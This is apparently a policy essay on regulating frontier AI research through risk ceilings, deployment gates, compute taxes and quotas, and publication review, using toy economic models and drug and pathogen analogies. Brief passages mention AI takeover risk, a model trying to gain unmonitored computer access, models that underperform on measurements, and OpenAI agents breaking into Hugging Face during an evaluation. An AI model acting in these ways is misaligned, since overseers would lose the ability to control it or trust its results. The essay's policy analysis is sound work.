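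Officials can also quantify the risk and cap it. Suppose they forbid the developer in the example to do any net harm to other people. It must then offset each unit of compute in C with 0.8 units in A. With 100 units, the developer puts about 44 into A and 56 into C, which yields 133 units of safety and 267 of capability. If it doubles its compute, it must also double the units of safety it produces.

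AI Futures Project considers a cap on the estimated existential risk from each leading AI company the ideal form of regulation, if a government could carry it out well. The government would appoint several outside assessors and give them the same access as employees at each company. Each assessor would estimate the risk that the company's operations over a coming period would cause an existential catastrophe, such as human extinction or a permanent loss of control to AI. The government would take a weighted average of the estimates, using the same weights for every company, and require each company's average to stay below a ceiling, for example 1 per cent a month.

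The group's worked example starts when AI can do all of a company's programming. The group assumes that companies moving at full speed would need another 18 months to build AI that outperforms top human experts at virtually everything, and that this would carry a 75 per cent chance of an irreversible AI takeover. It estimates that the ceiling could reduce that chance to around 40 per cent while keeping the United States ahead of China. With three leading companies, that is roughly 1 per cent per company per month.

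If three companies each run an independent 1 per cent risk of catastrophe every month for 18 months, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 42 per cent. But a monthly limit on risk that works will slow the companies down. If they took 30 months instead, the same limit would allow a total risk of about 60 per cent, so it would have to be lower for longer periods to keep the total risk the same.

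AI Futures Project proposes a risk limit of 1 per cent because it thinks even that would be very hard to achieve while the technology is changing so fast. These are terrible odds by the standards of other industries. The project compares them with the US limit for aircraft, a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight-hour. Companies might need plans for a training run that produces a more capable model than they expected, or for a model they catch trying to get unmonitored access to their computers.

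The group acknowledges weaknesses in its proposal. The proposal depends on competent assessors who can quantify the risk accurately, and the outside reviews that companies now accept, such as one by the evaluator METR, don't quantify it. Companies will press the assessors to find their systems safe. A government could use the assessments to punish a company it dislikes, and because the assessments rest on judgement, nobody could prove the bias. A monthly assessment may also miss harm that comes through other companies, for instance when a competitor steals a model or trains its own on the model's answers.

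The weakness that matters most for research policy is that a monthly ceiling on risk may do little for research that takes years to pay off. It rewards whatever lowers next month's risk, such as closer monitoring or withdrawing a model that has misbehaved. Announcing the ceiling well in advance would help, because a company that expects to face a strict limit in three years has a reason to start the research now.

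### The White House accord and the bills in Congress

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, is the most prominent person in the AI industry to support allowing deployment only after safety is shown. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published in June 2026, he called for qualified outsiders to test every model trained with more than a certain amount of compute. These mandatory tests would cover cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could block a model only if it posed unacceptable risks in one of these four areas, and there would be protections against political favouritism. Amodei had previously supported only transparency laws, because he thought rules written before the risks were clear would probably miss them. He now favours an approach modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies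 aircraft.

The companies have so far agreed to something much weaker. On 29 September, President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI, signed a voluntary accord that Trump called "morally binding". Its formal name is the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, report that each company promised "robust internal controls", an independent external auditor to check whether they work, and a board committee to evaluate the auditors' reports. The accord leaves open the possibility that these steps could later become law.

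The accord originally had no deadlines, but the White House published some on 3 December (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*). By 31 December, each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire its external auditor, and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, it should have minimum standards for those controls, and it will aim to have held a board committee meeting to review compliance. The companies have not set a date for the auditors to finish their work, and a company can release a model without waiting for them. The accord may produce useful information, but it doesn't make deployment conditional on showing safety.

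Congress has not made reviews mandatory. On the day of the signing, Senator Mark Warner asked the Senate to pass an AI safety bill by unanimous consent, but Senator Ted Cruz's objection stopped it (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*). Everett and Gold reported the same day that wider negotiations had stalled (2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*).

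In October, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to lawmakers. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) says the draft would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, through a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a loss of control. Anthropic said the draft represented the proposals it had been making since June.

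The draft is hard to reconcile with Amodei's comparison to aircraft, though. An aircraft stays on the ground until its maker has shown that it is safe, whereas the draft lets a developer sell a model unless the government can establish that disaster is close. The difference matters most when the evidence is inconclusive, as it often will be, because the developer could then start selling under the draft but would have to do more research if it had to show safety first. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, argues that the draft might even make it legally harder to stop a dangerous release than it is today.

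*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three stronger bills that were under discussion by early December. All three would set up a new regulator in the Commerce Department, and none would override stronger state laws.

| Proposal | Who examines the developer or its model | What can stop a release |
|---|---|---|
| White House accord | An auditor the company hires | Nothing in the accord |
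| Anthropic's draft | Registered evaluators, whom the company may pay | A government finding of imminent, very large harm |
| FRONTIER Act (Trahan) | Licensed private verifiers | The Commerce Department, if a catastrophe is imminent |
| MONITOR Act (Schiff) | Independent private verifiers | Failure to get a licence |
| SAFE AI Act (Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer) | Government evaluators inside the company | The commerce secretary, if the model seems unacceptably dangerous |

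The FRONTIER Act mostly regulates a company's procedures. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that supports the bill, says the verifiers would judge whether a developer's safety framework adequately reduces catastrophic risk, and a separate auditor would certify that the developer follows it. Penalties would be up to $1 million per violation per day, according to a summary of the July version from the Office of Rep. Trahan (2026). That would be serious for a small company, but perhaps not for one with tens of billions in revenue. The revised bill has no binding federal safety standards, whereas the MONITOR Act would require a licence before release.

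The SAFE AI Act goes furthest. Models would have to meet government standards, and evaluators would test them before internal or public deployment. The regulator could also limit how fast a company's models gain capability. The bill is the only one of the three with sponsors from both parties. Its Republican sponsor, Representative Maloy, wants companies to "show they've done their homework" before wide release, according to a 2026 statement from the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*. The sponsors released the draft text on 2 December. Hashim and colleagues consider the bill's timetable its biggest problem. The commerce secretary could issue emergency orders almost at once, but most of the other rules would take effect only after 18 months.

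### Catalytic converters and drug trials

Rules of this kind have led companies to innovate before. Economists call a standard "technology-forcing" if companies can't yet meet it when the government adopts it. The classic example is the US Clean Air Act of 1970, which required new cars to emit about 90 per cent less carbon monoxide and hydrocarbons by the 1975 model year, with a similar cut in nitrogen oxides a year later. Carmakers insisted that they couldn't do this in time, but the law barred them from selling models that failed the federal test. By 1975 most new American cars had catalytic converters, which turn the pollutants in exhaust into less harmful gases.

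Congress had set a limit on emissions without choosing a technology. Some of the important work came from outside the car industry. The glassmaker Corning, for example, developed a ceramic honeycomb to hold the catalyst. The catalytic converter also let engineers retune engines for fuel economy, which earlier pollution controls had made worse. Because the limit applied regardless of the purpose of the research, it could reward an invention that helped with both emissions and fuel economy.

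The Environmental Protection Agency delayed the 1975 exhaust standards by a year and set looser ones in the meantime, and Congress later postponed the full targets several times. Carmakers knew that no government would stop the sale of nearly every American car. Chemists had also been working on catalytic converters for decades, so the law did more to make companies perfect and install a known device than to make them discover a new one. This case supports using deployment gates for safety techniques that already partly work, but it is weaker evidence that a gate could produce a solution to alignment. Testers could also measure exhaust in grams per mile, while AI safety has no comparable unit.

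Most AI proposals more closely resemble drug approval. Since 1962, American drug companies have had to show from well-controlled studies that a new drug works, as well as that it is safe. This helped make the controlled trial a routine part of developing a medicine. A similar effect in AI would be valuable, since better ways of testing models are themselves a result of safety research. But the economist Sam Peltzman argued in 1973 that the 1962 law had cut the number of new drugs by more than half without much improving their quality. Other researchers attribute part of the fall to a shortage of easy discoveries.

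Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist who has written a history of the US Food and Drug Administration, doubts that AI regulators could simply copy its methods. *An FDA for AI?* (2024), which he wrote with Carson Ezell, begins with the difficulty of defining what the regulator would approve. A drug is the same molecule after approval, but customers can retrain an AI model or connect it to new tools, and several companies may contribute to the final system. Some of the possible harms are also too poorly understood for anyone to give them a sensible probability, and they can spread well beyond the user. Carpenter and Ezell still think that better tests, and experience with other kinds of AI regulation, could make approval more workable.

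Their objections apply most strongly to a single approval before public release. A safety case for a stated use works somewhat better for changing products, because the developer has to make a new case when the use changes. It doesn't help when probabilities are unknown, a problem that affects a numerical risk ceiling even more than a fixed test.

### Delay

Requiring proof of safety before deployment makes people wait longer for useful systems, and some lose a lot by waiting. Amodei makes this complaint about medicine in the same essay where he calls for testing AI. A drug typically takes seven or eight years to get through the regulatory process, and Amodei fears that AI will discover so many drugs that the process will be overwhelmed.

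Delay is also how a gate creates its incentive. If the developer's 310 is a year's revenue, each month of waiting costs it about 26, and it will pay up to that much for research that gets it through the gate a month sooner. This works only when the developer's own effort can shorten the wait. A queue at an understaffed agency costs the developer as much but encourages no research. A government that wants a gate therefore has to pay for enough assessors and have tests for them to use. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) objects to an OpenAI blueprint for federal rules because the blueprint's evaluations, audits and safety condition for government purchasing all rely on methods that don't exist yet. Much of the case for gates depends on whether such tests can measure safety at all.

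### Capture by the largest companies

Established companies often benefit from strict rules because newcomers find it harder to comply. In the example, meeting the requirement of 90 units of safety reduces the capability of the developer with 100 units of compute by less than a quarter. A newcomer with 30 units of compute would have to put all of them into the inspection tool, and would produce 30 units of capability instead of 120. A newcomer with fewer than 30 couldn't sell anything.

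Part of the answer is to exempt small developers, as Amodei's compute threshold would. A cap on net harm is also fairer than a fixed test, because it requires more safety from developers whose capabilities do more harm. A newcomer might not have to invent its own inspection tool if it could buy one from a company that had already passed.

Exemptions don't stop large companies from influencing the standard. According to Bot Mutiny, Anthropic's draft would let companies pay their own evaluators as long as the payment doesn't depend on the result. An evaluator that wants to be hired again next year still has a reason to be lenient. Having the government assign the evaluators and collect the fees would be safer. Averaging several assessors' judgments, as AI Futures Project proposes, would also reduce what a company gains by winning over one of them.

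### Models that stay inside the company

A release gate may encourage a developer to keep its best model to itself. Suppose a unit of capability earns the developer 1 if it sells the model, and some smaller amount if it uses the model only internally, mainly to speed up its own research. The developer would have 310 units to sell if it passed the gate but 400 to use internally if it skipped the gate, so it would earn more by skipping if each unit used internally were worth more than about 0.78. It would then do no safety research, and the public would still face the risk that the model is stolen or escapes.

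A developer can avoid a safety requirement that applies only to release by keeping its model in-house. Withholding an ordinary product would be absurd, since an unsold car earns nothing. It makes more sense for AI that can do AI research, because an unreleased model may be most valuable to the company that built it. As models improve, companies will probably find it easier to forgo release, so a requirement that applies only to release will constrain them less.

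The SAFE AI Act also requires testing before internal use, with government evaluators working on site. Companies can then no longer avoid review by keeping a model internal, but inspectors get more work and access to the companies' most valuable secrets. The requirement also can't prevent every accident before approval. Evaluators have to run a model to find out what it can do, and OpenAI was running such an evaluation when its agents broke into Hugging Face.

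## The case for taxing or rationing compute

A developer can avoid a rule about release by keeping its models in-house, but it can't train or study them without chips. All frontier research uses compute, whatever the company calls it. Officials can also measure compute, and cloud providers can see whether a customer is training a model or running a finished one.

Taxing compute also has practical advantages. Faivre and Cen point out in *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* that governments already have people who assess, collect and audit taxes, and that companies know how to pay them. In the United States, Congress can pass major tax legislation with a simple majority, while most other bills can need 60 votes in the Senate.

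The simplest policy is a flat tax on every unit of compute. A government could add credits for developers whose systems meet a safety standard, or spend the revenue on safety research. It could also ration compute by requiring companies to use a minimum share for a particular purpose.

### What a flat tax does to the three projects

Each project in the three-project example uses one unit of compute, so a flat tax of *t* reduces the developer's gain to 1 − *t* from A, 3 − *t* from B and 4 − *t* from C. The developer still ranks them C, B, A. As the tax rises, the inspection tool in A becomes unprofitable first, when *t* exceeds 1, followed by B above 3 and the larger training run in C above 4. A tax of 3.5 would leave only C profitable.

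A tax that matched the effect on other people would charge 2 for a unit of compute in C and 0.5 for a unit in B, and would pay the developer 2.5 for a unit in A. A flat tax can't do this because it charges the same rate for all three, so it changes how much research developers do but not which research they prefer.

Reducing research can still benefit society. Suppose compute costs 3 a unit and the developer can buy as much as it likes. It runs project C, which earns it 4 per unit but is worth only 2 to society, a net social loss of 1. A tax slightly above 1 per unit would make C unprofitable. Project A, worth 3.5 to society, would be worth running, but the developer wouldn't have run it even without the tax.

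In *A compute tax is a REALLY dumb idea*, the economist Brian Albrecht calls a compute tax "about as bad as a tax can be" by the usual benchmarks of public finance, such as output and total surplus. This is a good objection if the research harms nobody, because the tax then only reduces output, but it is much weaker if developers are buying compute for projects that do society more harm than good. The disagreement is mostly about the size of the harm, and to set a flat tax, the government must estimate the average harm from a unit of compute without knowing how it will be used.

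### When dearer compute makes developers safer

Developers might also respond to a tax by changing how carefully they work. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager modeled this possibility in 2023. The race in their model is similar to the one in their later work on certification, and developers buy compute and divide it between performance and safety. A developer's chance of winning equals its share of total performance. The winner gets a fixed reward unless there is a disaster, in which case every developer bears a cost.

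If *X*(p) is the compute a developer spends on performance and *X*(s) is what it spends on safety, the model assumes that:

- performance = *B* × *X*(p)^*β*
- safety = *A* × *X*(s)^*α* ÷ performance^*θ*

Safety here means the odds of avoiding a disaster, so a safety level of 4 means a four in five chance of avoiding one. The exponents *α* and *β* set how quickly safety and performance improve with compute, and *A* and *B* set how productive the two kinds of research are. The key parameter, *θ*, sets how much harder a system becomes to make safe as its performance improves.

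If a developer doubles both kinds of spending, its safety changes by a factor of 2^(*α* − *θβ*). When *α* and *β* are both 0.5, doubling all the compute raises safety by about 19 per cent if *θ* is 0.5 and lowers it by about 16 per cent if *θ* is 1.5. Safety falls in the second case because the extra performance creates more danger than the extra safety work removes. Among identical developers, a higher compute price improves safety only if *θ* is greater than *α* ÷ *β*.

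A compute tax should appeal most to people who think alignment gets much harder as systems improve. If safety work keeps up easily, the tax may do harm by making that work more expensive. There is little evidence about which case is closer to reality. Jensen and colleagues mention one study in which helpful and harmless language models improved at similar rates as they grew, but a chatbot's good behaviour may not be strong evidence about far more capable systems. Jensen and colleagues' own model also has no equivalent of project B, because each unit of compute goes to either safety or performance.

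The model gives odder results when a government can charge developers different prices. Making compute cheap enough for one developer can bring the chance of a safe outcome as close to certainty as you like. Its rivals become practically unable to compete, so it can afford to concentrate on safety. (This stops being strictly true if the developer also wants better performance for its own sake.)

In the model, a modest discount for a slightly more careful developer can backfire because the less careful rival responds to the stronger competition by cutting safety, and the careful developer may not be able to make up for it. If the rival received the discount instead, it would be under less pressure and could spend more on safety, while the careful developer would be reluctant to cut its own safety spending.

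The result depends on what "careful" means. In the main comparison, the careful developer believes safety is harder to achieve. If the difference in beliefs is large enough, helping it is better than helping its rival, at least when only the winner of the race can cause a disaster. If the careful developer instead expects a disaster to harm it more, helping the less careful one is better under many of the assumptions tested. Jensen and colleagues found these patterns by solving the model numerically for many sets of values but did not prove them.

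An exemption from a compute tax is a discount, so exempting a developer with a somewhat better reputation for safety could make the race more dangerous. *Compute pricing and the AI safety tax*, by quevivasbien, who co-wrote the model, concludes that changing prices alone is not an especially promising way to improve safety, and that discounts for passing a safety audit would probably work much better.

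### Credits for safety

Faivre and Cen describe roughly this kind of tax, one that is lower for companies whose systems do well on benchmarks for safety, fairness or privacy. The table shows what the developer would gain from each project under a tax of 3.5 that is waived entirely if the system passes the safety standard.

| Project | No tax | Flat tax | Tax, with A and B exempt | Tax, with only A exempt |
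|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: inspection tool | 1 | −2.5 | 1 | 1 |
| B: better training feedback | 3 | −0.5 | 3 | −0.5 |
| C: larger training run | 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The developer chooses A under a strict standard and B under a lenient one. The strict standard works only if the tax is above 3, or three-quarters of what C earns, because an exemption can't make A worth more than the 1 it earns untaxed. A lower tax would be enough if the government paid cash to developers whose credits exceeded their tax, but that policy would be a prize funded by a compute tax.

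Faivre and Cen think benchmark exemptions could be fragile. Officials would have to choose the benchmarks carefully, keep them up to date, and watch for companies that improve their scores without reducing the danger.

### Spending the revenue on safety research

The revenue from a compute tax could instead fund safety research elsewhere, without trying to change the developer's choice. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, the economist Charles Jones (2025) estimates how much such research might be worth. As Gan notes, Jones asks on the last page whether a tax on GPUs, the chips that do most AI computing, should pay for it.

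Jones starts from the value that US agencies place on a life when they write safety rules, which is about $10 million. At that value, avoiding a 1 per cent risk of death is worth $100,000 a person, more than a year's GDP per person. What society should spend also depends on whether the spending works. Jones makes a rough calculation by multiplying three cautious figures:

- spending 1 per cent more reduces the risk by 0.01 per cent
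- the risk is 1 per cent over the next two decades
- the value of a person's remaining life is 180 times their annual consumption

This gives about 1.8 per cent of GDP a year. In most of the scenarios Jones tries with a fuller model, spending at least 1 per cent is worthwhile, even if future generations are given no weight. The exceptions are mainly scenarios where the risk is low and spending does little to reduce it.

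One per cent of US GDP is nearly $300 billion. The Tax Foundation, a think tank, cites a Goldman Sachs estimate that a few of the largest American cloud companies will invest $581 billion in 2026. To raise the whole sum, a compute tax would have to take the equivalent of half that investment, so Jones's figures support spending on safety more than they support any particular way of raising the money.

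The three-project example shows the same difficulty. If compute costs 3, the developer makes a profit of 1 on each unit of C, so a tax can raise at most 1 per unit before the developer stops. The tax on three units of C then pays for one unit of A, run by an outside group with nothing to sell. The three units of C harm other people by 6 and A benefits them by 2.5, so the tax offsets less than half of the harm. If the grants office picked B by mistake, the total harm would rise to 6.5. A government can tax compute without judging research, but somebody has to judge it when deciding how to spend the revenue.

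### Reserving compute for customers

A quota limits research directly. The AI Futures Project suggests requiring each leading company to use at least 70 per cent of its compute to run models for outside customers. Another 25 per cent would go to safety research that the company publishes, which leaves 5 per cent for capability research.

The customer minimum works much like a flat tax. Suppose a developer has 100 units of compute and uses 50 for C and 50 to serve customers. With a 70 per cent minimum, it has 30 left for research and puts them all into C. The harm from its research falls from 100 to 60, but the developer has no more reason than before to choose A.

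But a quota has advantages over a tax. A developer that expects enormous profits from winning the race may pay the tax and carry on, whereas a quota limits its research however much it values winning. The developer also keeps earning money from the compute it gives up. And because the same percentage applies to every leading developer, a government would find it hard to use the rule against one it disliked.

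Auditors would have to check that the customer work is real. A company could pay an outside firm to generate training data with its models and then buy the data back, or it could train new models on records of what its customers did. AI Futures Project would ban both. It suggests giving auditors about as much access as a trusted employee, although heavy penalties and protection for whistleblowers might be enough. A 100 per cent minimum would in effect pause the training of new frontier models. But a company could prepare by stockpiling training data, and its staff could still find ways to run existing models more cheaply.

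The group's main reservation is that a constant minimum share provides most of the extra time while AI is still relatively weak. They would rather have that time later, when moving too fast is more dangerous and AI systems can help more with alignment research. The government could raise the minimum as measured capability increased, but companies would then have a reason to make their models do badly on the measurements.

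Seventy per cent would be a large change. According to figures Gan takes from Anthropic's IPO filing, paying customers accounted for at most 38 per cent of the company's compute spending in 2025 and 27 per cent in the first half of 2026.

### Who should give up compute for safety

Gan compares two ways a government could move more compute into safety research, by taking it from customers or from capability research. The model's hypothetical company starts with 50 per cent of its compute in capability research, 5 per cent in safety research and 45 per cent serving customers.

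Gan takes the timetable of 18 months of full-speed development and the 75 per cent chance of an AI takeover from the AI Futures Project's worked example. Gan's regulator tries to reduce this chance within two limits. Customers can lose no more than a set amount of service, which in the main case is 11.5 per cent of what they would have received over the 18 months, and no advance in capability can arrive more than a year late.

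Taking the compute from customers raises safety's share to 14.8 per cent and cuts the customers' share to 35.2 per cent. Capability advances on the same schedule as before, and the chance of catastrophe falls to about 58 per cent. Doing most of the extra safety work early lowers it to 51 per cent, because knowledge gained early reduces all the later danger. Customers also lose less early on, when models are weaker and there is less compute to divide.

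Taking the compute from capability research also slows the company down. Halving capability research's share of compute extends the 18 months by only about four months, because the company's total compute keeps growing and doubling compute less than doubles the speed of research.

Slower progress gives safety researchers more time before each new capability arrives, but it also exposes people to existing systems for longer. In Gan's main case the extra time matters more, so a unit of safety compute taken from capability research cuts 25 per cent more risk than one taken from customers. If safety research were less than about a sixth as productive as Gan assumes, slowing capability research would by itself increase the risk. The productivity of safety research also affects the case for a flat tax, since a slowdown is more valuable if people learn something useful about safety in the meantime.

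Customers still lose something when research slows, because they get better models later and wait longer for the compute that capability research will release when it finishes. Gan finds that customers alone should give up compute if they could use more than about 63.5 per cent of the total once the research ends. Otherwise, capability research should give up some too.

The first answer conflicts with a 70 per cent customer minimum, since it would give customers less compute than they have now. But the answer depends on the company. If more than 64 per cent of its compute starts in capability research, it is better to take compute from research, however much customers could use. At least 73 per cent of Anthropic's compute spending in the first half of 2026 went on something other than paying customers. If all of that was capability research, slowing the research would be the better choice.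 But the figure includes free users and internal use, so the research share could be below 64 per cent.

### Why spillovers matter more than productivity

Gan's regulator may have to set the shares before anyone knows how safety research works. To test how much worse this makes the outcome, Gan sets up 13 cases that vary how productive safety research is, whether its results still work on stronger models, whether it benefits from growing compute, whether the danger continues afterwards, and whether safety research also advances capability. For each case, Gan compares the best fixed rule chosen without knowing which case is true with the best one chosen by someone who knows.

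| | Ten cases without spillover into capability | Three cases with spillover |
|---|---|---|
| Largest cost of ignorance, main assumptions | 0.28 percentage points of risk | 8.36 points |
| Largest cost across 12 other sets of assumptions | 1.13 points | 7.2 to 10.7 points, depending on the set |

The risk of catastrophe depends heavily on how productive safety research is. If it is a quarter as productive as in the main case, the chance of catastrophe is close to 97 per cent even under the recommended rule. But a regulator who knew this would still choose almost the same shares, because weaker research makes all the feasible rules worse and has little effect on which is best.

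Spillover from safety research to capability leaves room for more safety research within the limit on lost services. In these cases, a unit of safety compute advances capability a fifth as much as a unit of capability research does, so better models arrive sooner and customers lose less than the regulator expected. With the main limit on lost services, and customers able to use all the freed compute, the chance of catastrophe under the fixed rule is 58.7 per cent with spillover and 58.1 per cent without it. A regulator who knew about the spillover would have reduced it to 53.2 per cent. Most of the harm from not knowing is therefore the missed chance to do more safety research, and very little is extra danger from faster progress.

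In the same setting, learning whether there is spillover would reduce the largest loss from ignorance from 5.9 points to zero, while learning whether safety research is weak would not reduce it at all. This is quite a strong argument for measuring how much safety projects advance capability, even while nobody can measure their safety benefits well. The argument assumes that the regulator could learn the answer perfectly and for free, and it covers only one amount of spillover, which is close to project A's but far below project B's.

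All these figures follow from judgements about a scenario, and Gan says they are not estimates of the real risk. If the chance of catastrophe starts at 25 per cent instead of 75, the same kind of early safety work lowers it to 14 per cent, and the choice between customers and research stays the same. That choice is much more sensitive to how quickly the benefit of extra compute shrinks as customers get more of it. The model also includes only one company, which obeys the rule, and represents a rival only through the one-year limit on delay.

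Companies don't yet keep the accounts such a rule would need. Anthropic has estimated that about 6 per cent of its research compute went to safety, but the estimate relies on best-effort labels for one week. Its filing describes compute as a single pool that the company plans as a whole, not workload by workload.

### Which compute to tax

A government that taxes compute has to choose what unit to tax. One option is the token, a fragment of text that a model reads or writes. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, recommend studying a surcharge on tokens at the point of sale, mainly as a way to address the economic effects of automation. The surcharge would apply where people use AI, so a company couldn't avoid it by moving its data centre abroad.

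A token tax is poorly suited to steering research, though. As Faivre and Cen point out, it misses the training of new models. It also makes serving customers less profitable while leaving internal research untaxed, so it pushes companies toward internal research, the opposite of what a customer minimum does. Irwin and colleagues themselves discuss reasons to prefer a tax on the number of calculations a chip performs.

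Taxing purchases of data-centre time would cover both training and customer use, but the largest developers could avoid the tax by building their own data centres, unless the government also taxed internal use. A tax on electricity would be harder to avoid, because utilities already meter electricity and all AI work needs it. But a data centre's meter doesn't distinguish AI from ordinary computing, and a developer could reduce its tax bill by buying more efficient chips instead of doing less research.

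Both a purchase tax and an electricity tax give companies a reason to move computation to another state or country. Companies can't easily move an existing data centre, so the main danger is probably that they would build the next one elsewhere. Unlike ordinary pollution, which would move with the factory, a catastrophe caused by AI could still reach people in the country that imposed the tax. That country would also have lost the tax revenue and its access to the site. Faivre and Cen think governments could reduce this movement by adopting taxes together.

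American politicians have started proposing such taxes, though mostly for other reasons. Virginia's lawmakers have approved what Faivre and Cen believe is the first US tax tied directly to data centres' electricity use. In Congress, a Senate bill introduced in June would tax "systemically important AI activity", and it was sent to the Finance Committee the same day (FastDemocracy, *S 4825*, 2026). Representative Salinas's *Data Center Community Reinvestment Act of 2026* would tax data-centre electricity nationally. Senator Bernie Sanders wants large AI companies to pay a one-time tax in shares into a public fund, which would spread the profits from AI without changing the price of compute.

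Ron Wyden, the senior Democrat on the Senate Finance Committee, published a draft plan on 6 August to put an excise tax on data centres that mainly handle AI work and remove existing tax incentives for building them, partly to offset the burden on consumers (Nextgov, *Senate Finance panel's top Dem proposes excise tax on new data centers*, 2026). The Senate Finance Committee's white paper (2026) would exempt internet infrastructure, small corporate IT departments that don't sell computing services, and small local operators that don't supply the largest cloud companies. These exemptions depend on who owns the data centre and what it sells, so they would not favour A over C.

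Wyden would also remove an incentive that lets companies deduct the full cost of equipment at once instead of over several years. In July, Senator Mark Warner proposed ending this immediate deduction for data centres, as Leddy reports in *Experts unpack proliferating AI tax proposals*. Ending it would make compute more expensive, much as a flat tax would. The Tax Foundation objects that changing the timing of deductions would discourage some investment in data centres without raising much revenue in the long run, and that the proposals could drive AI investment overseas. Someone who wants to slow the growth of compute would be happy with less investment and little revenue, but would not want the data centres to move abroad.

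## The case for conditions on publication, to restrict or to require it

Conditions on publication govern who learns the results of research without restricting the research itself, whereas a compute tax charges for research regardless of what anyone learns from it. A funder could therefore pay for a project that advances both safety and capability, and try to control where each kind of knowledge goes.

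Some people who favour conditions on publication want reviewers to hold back capability insights so that only safety insights spread. Others want to require developers to publish everything, so that no developer can hold a lead by keeping a capability insight secret.

### Reviewing results before release

Suppose a charity funds the inspection tool in project A and wants to restrict the capability insight that comes with it. The grant would require the researchers to state at the start what capability gains they expect, and to report any others that arise. Before publication, a reviewer from outside the project would read the draft and sort the findings. The researchers could publish most of the safety findings immediately. If a finding also helped capability, the reviewer could delay it, remove the details needed to reproduce it, or share it only with named parties, such as a government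 institute and the safety teams at a few developers.

The three-project example shows what a perfect reviewer could achieve. Suppose one rival, the same size as the developer, adopts whatever it learns and gains as much safety and capability from it as the developer does. The table shows how publication changes the effect on people outside both companies.

| Project | Publish nothing | Publish everything | Publish only the safety insight |
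|---|---|---|---|
| A: inspection tool | 0 | +2.5 | +3 |
| B: better training feedback | 0 | −0.5 | +1 |
| C: larger training run | 0 | −2 | 0 |

Full publication is good for other people if the project is A and bad if it is B or C. Review improves A's result only slightly, but it turns B's loss of 0.5 into a gain of 1. That is an advantage over a category subsidy, which handles B badly.

But the reviewer has to be able to separate the safety insight from the capability insight, which would have been hard in the best-known cases. A paper on InstructGPT that left out the part that advanced capability would have left out the method itself. A reviewer of the work on induction heads would have had to foresee its influence on Mamba, a later model architecture.

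Sharing results only with named parties is also harder in AI than in biology. A biologist can send the details of a dangerous virus to vaccine makers, who have no wish to release it. A safety researcher who sends a new technique to the leading AI developers is giving it to the companies best able to use it to make their models more capable. Only those companies can apply the technique to the most powerful models, so it can't make those models safer unless they receive it. Restricted sharing may keep an insight from criminals and smaller rivals, but it probably does little to slow the leading developers.

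### What AI safety funders ask for

The best-documented AI safety grants don't seem to involve much review of this kind. The Alignment Project, an international fund launched in 2025, awarded more than £27 million to over 60 projects in its first round, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project*. Its backers include several governments and charities, along with OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services.

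Applicants to the Alignment Project asked whether they would need approval to publish. The UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025) says that any restrictions would depend on the project and its funder. Projects backed by venture capital might face limits to protect commercial or sensitive information.

The model contract from DSIT, the British government department responsible for the institute, leaves ownership of the results with the researchers and gives the department a licence to publish them. Its terms have 30 headings, including confidentiality, intellectual property and publicity, but none for reviewing papers before release. The contract defines confidential information broadly enough to include anything the parties develop during the funded work, so the department might have some say over disclosure, but this general clause doesn't specify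 how to handle a capability insight.

The Alignment Project's selection criteria lean towards openness. The UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* says applicants should explain how they will spread their findings, and none of the five criteria for first-stage applications covers how far the work would advance capability. The tax credit proposed by Americans for Responsible Innovation also leans towards openness, since it would require developers to publish.

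### Rules for dangerous pathogen research

Biologists have argued about restricting results for much longer than AI researchers have. In 2011, two teams altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it could spread through the air between ferrets. A US advisory board asked the journals *Science* and *Nature* to leave out the details needed to repeat the work. Officials looked for a way to send the full papers to scientists with a good reason to see them, but never found a practical one. The board reversed its advice in March 2012 after seeing revised versions, and both papers came out in full that year.

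Since then, the US government has relied mainly on its control of funding. In October 2014 it paused funding for new "gain-of-function" research on influenza and two coronaviruses, meaning research that makes a pathogen more dangerous. It lifted the pause in December 2017 and required a special review of such projects instead. President Trump ordered another suspension in May 2025. The White House's *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research* (2025) blames the previous administration for insufficient oversight.

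The permanent rules took another 14 months. Until then, it was unclear whether the categories in earlier policies would remain, as the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* points out.

The U.S. Government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) bans federal money for research that makes a pathogen more dangerous in any of seven ways, such as helping it spread or resist treatment, if this could seriously harm society. A project that might have such a result can get funding only after several checks:

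- The lead scientist states in writing whether the project might produce a dangerous result.
- A panel of at least five specialists at the scientist's institution helps weigh the risks and benefits, and plan changes to the experiment that would avoid the danger.
- A single national body of officials and experts advises the funding agency, normally within 90 days.
- If the work later takes a dangerous turn, the scientist must stop at once and report it within 24 hours.

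The national body can audit up to a quarter of the projects that scientists have declared harmless each year. A scientist or institution that breaks the rules can lose federal life sciences funding for up to five years.

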